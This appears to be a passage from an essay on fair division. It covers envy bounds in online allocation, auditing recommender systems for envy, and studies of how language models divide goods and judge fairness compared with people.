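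Envy per item falls from 0.014 to 0.0014, but total envy grows tenfold. "Vanishing" envy is therefore much weaker than EF1, which would keep envy to at most 1 here. Someone 141 meals behind might not be consoled by the falling average, although each person has by then received about 10,000 meals.

Benade and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better against such an adversary, because envy must grow at least as fast as (T/n)^(r/2) for any r below 1, which is almost the rate of the random rule. Simple alternatives, such as giving each item to the most envious person, can do far worse. A more careful deterministic rule nearly matches the random one. At each step, it calculates an upper limit on the chance of ending with too much envy if all later items went to random people, then gives the current item to whoever keeps that limit lowest.

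Better information allows stronger guarantees. If the food bank waits and allocates m items at a time, envy grows roughly like √(T/m). If people either want an item or don't, the food bank can achieve EF1 by choosing at random among those who want it and have received the fewest items so far.

The random rule can also be very wasteful. If ten people each want a different tenth of the items, each gets on average only a tenth of what they want, when everyone could have had all of it. *Fairness-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Dynamic Fair Division* (2019) proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm with vanishing envy can guarantee people more than about 1/n of what some other allocation would have given all of them. Giving each item to whoever values it most is efficient but can create a lot of envy. If Ann values every item at 1 and Ben values every item at 1/2, she gets everything and his envy is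 T/2.

The worst case may be too pessimistic for a real food bank, since donors don't choose their gifts to cause envy. *Fair and Efficient Online Allocations* (Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the adversary with random draws from a fixed, known distribution over a finite number of item types. It gives an algorithm that is always efficient and produces an allocation that is either EF1 or, with high probability, envy-free. To rely on this result, a food bank must judge whether next year's donations will resemble last year's.

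All these results measure envy at the end. Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026), in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, show how much earlier envy this can miss. Suppose Ann and Ben have identical tastes and know that 100 goods worth 0.99 each will arrive one at a time, followed by one worth 100. Giving Ann all the small goods and Ben the large one leaves a final gap of only 1, but Ben is behind for 100 rounds, and the gaps after each round add up to 5,000.5. If they alternate until the last good arrives, the gaps add up to only 149.5, but the final gap is 100.

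Goldberg and colleagues propose minimising the sum of the gaps, which favours alternating. But the sum counts the final gap only once, though one person may have to live with it long after the process ends. Minimising the sum is also computationally hard, even when everyone has the same tastes and all future goods are known. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient method can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best one.

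### Auditing for envy

An auditor can check afterwards whether a lottery took place, but records of results don't show who envies whom. If Ann receives adverts for nursing jobs and Ben receives adverts for engineering jobs, the records don't show whether she prefers hers or never had the chance to respond to his. An auditor can test for consistent decisions by comparing two copies of a network, without involving anyone, but needs Ann's reactions to Ben's adverts to test for envy.

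Do and colleagues designed an audit that obtains those reactions by sometimes showing one user the recommendations that another would have received. In their definition, π^m is the policy that chooses recommendations for user m, and u^m(π) is how satisfied m would be, on average, with policy π. The system is ε-envy-free if

u^m(π^n) ≤ u^m(π^m) + ε for all users m and n.

For each audited user, the audit works as follows:

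1. The auditor picks some other users whose recommendations might be better.
2. At each step, the audited user sees either their own recommendations or those of one of these other users, and the auditor records the response.
3. The auditor keeps a range of plausible values for the user's satisfaction with each policy. It drops another user's policy once it is confident that the policy is at most ε better than the user's own.
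4. It reports envy once it is confident that another policy is better, and no envy once it has dropped them all.

To protect the audited users, the auditor returns to their normal recommendations whenever further exploration might push their average satisfaction too low. The designer sets this limit by choosing α, the fraction of normal satisfaction that users may lose. If the limit isn't too strict, the number of steps needed for each comparison grows roughly as 1/η², where η measures how far apart the two policies are. The satisfaction lost grows only as 1/η, and users with envy can gain satisfaction because they see better recommendations during the audit than before.

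Comparing every pair of users would be impractical on a large platform, so Do and colleagues also define a weaker standard. In their tests, a system met it if at least 90% of users envied no more than 10% of other users, where envy meant preferring another user's recommendations to their own by more than 0.05. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs to test only 41 users against 75 others each, however many users the system has. In the simulations on the music and film data, the audit reduced users' satisfaction somewhat when the system was envy-free and increased it when it wasn't.

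Such a small sample can miss a small privileged group. Suppose one user in 10,000 gets recommendations that everyone else would prefer. The audit makes 41 × 75 = 3,075 comparisons, so there is about a 74% chance that it never includes one of these users' policies. An auditor who suspects favouritism towards insiders would have to deliberately choose whom to compare.

A system can also pass the audit while making poor recommendations. In one simulation, the system's model of people's tastes was so crude that everyone got the same popular items and there was no envy. Envy appeared when the model became somewhat more detailed, then declined as it became accurate.

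The method assumes that tastes and policies stay the same during the audit, and it needs access to the system's internal policies. Showing Ann what Ben would have seen may also reveal private information about him. Do and colleagues leave the privacy and ethical questions to the auditor. Auditing is also easier in their setting than in most allocation problems, because any number of people can receive the same recommendation and a bad one does little harm. A housing office can't let Jon live in Mara's flat for a month to find out whether he would prefer it. It could ask him, but would then have to rely on his prediction.

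### Language models as allocators

Designers can also ask a language model to divide things fairly without giving it a formula or algorithm. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested four models from 2024 on ten small problems that earlier researchers had given to people. The models had to find the fairest way to divide a few goods, and in some cases money, and answered each problem 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were envy-free 51.1% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people, and the other three models scored below people. Claude often avoided envy by giving each person one item they valued highly and, if necessary, throwing the rest away.

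People were much more likely than the models to make everyone equally well off. In one problem where only one allocation did this, 32.6% of people chose it. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. But when Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o a menu of allocations, it chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. A model's choice from a menu is therefore a poor predictor of the allocation it will produce without one.

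Instructions helped only a little. Given a prompt stating that the model cared about equality, GPT-4o produced equal allocations about 17% of the time and the other models almost never did. The models' explanations described handing out goods one by one to people who valued them highly, but often contained mistakes, such as comparing two values incorrectly. Changing the order of the people or goods in the prompt also affected the answers. Newer models probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so these percentages may be out of date.

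More recent models still judge fairness differently from people. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten items, and asked whether its share was acceptable or whether it would like to swap. The models' answers matched those of 150 people 55% to 67% of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest of the main models tested, matched 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4. Perfect agreement was impossible because people disagreed with each other, but GPT-5.6-Terra also matched the most common human answer less often than Phi-4 (68% versus 82%).

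The models were stricter than people about envy. They accepted envy-free shares more often than people did, but their approval fell sharply when a share was only EF1. The wording of the question also mattered. The models whose reasoning Han and colleagues examined considered proportional shares or envy when asked whether a share was acceptable, but considered their own gain when offered a swap. Training two models on the human answers mostly taught them to repeat the most common response.

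Such models are therefore a doubtful substitute for asking people whether they envy someone. In a safer design, the model would turn people's descriptions of what they want into numbers, and ordinary software would apply a published division rule and check the result for envy. The software would follow the rule every time, but someone would still have to ask each person whether their numbers were right.
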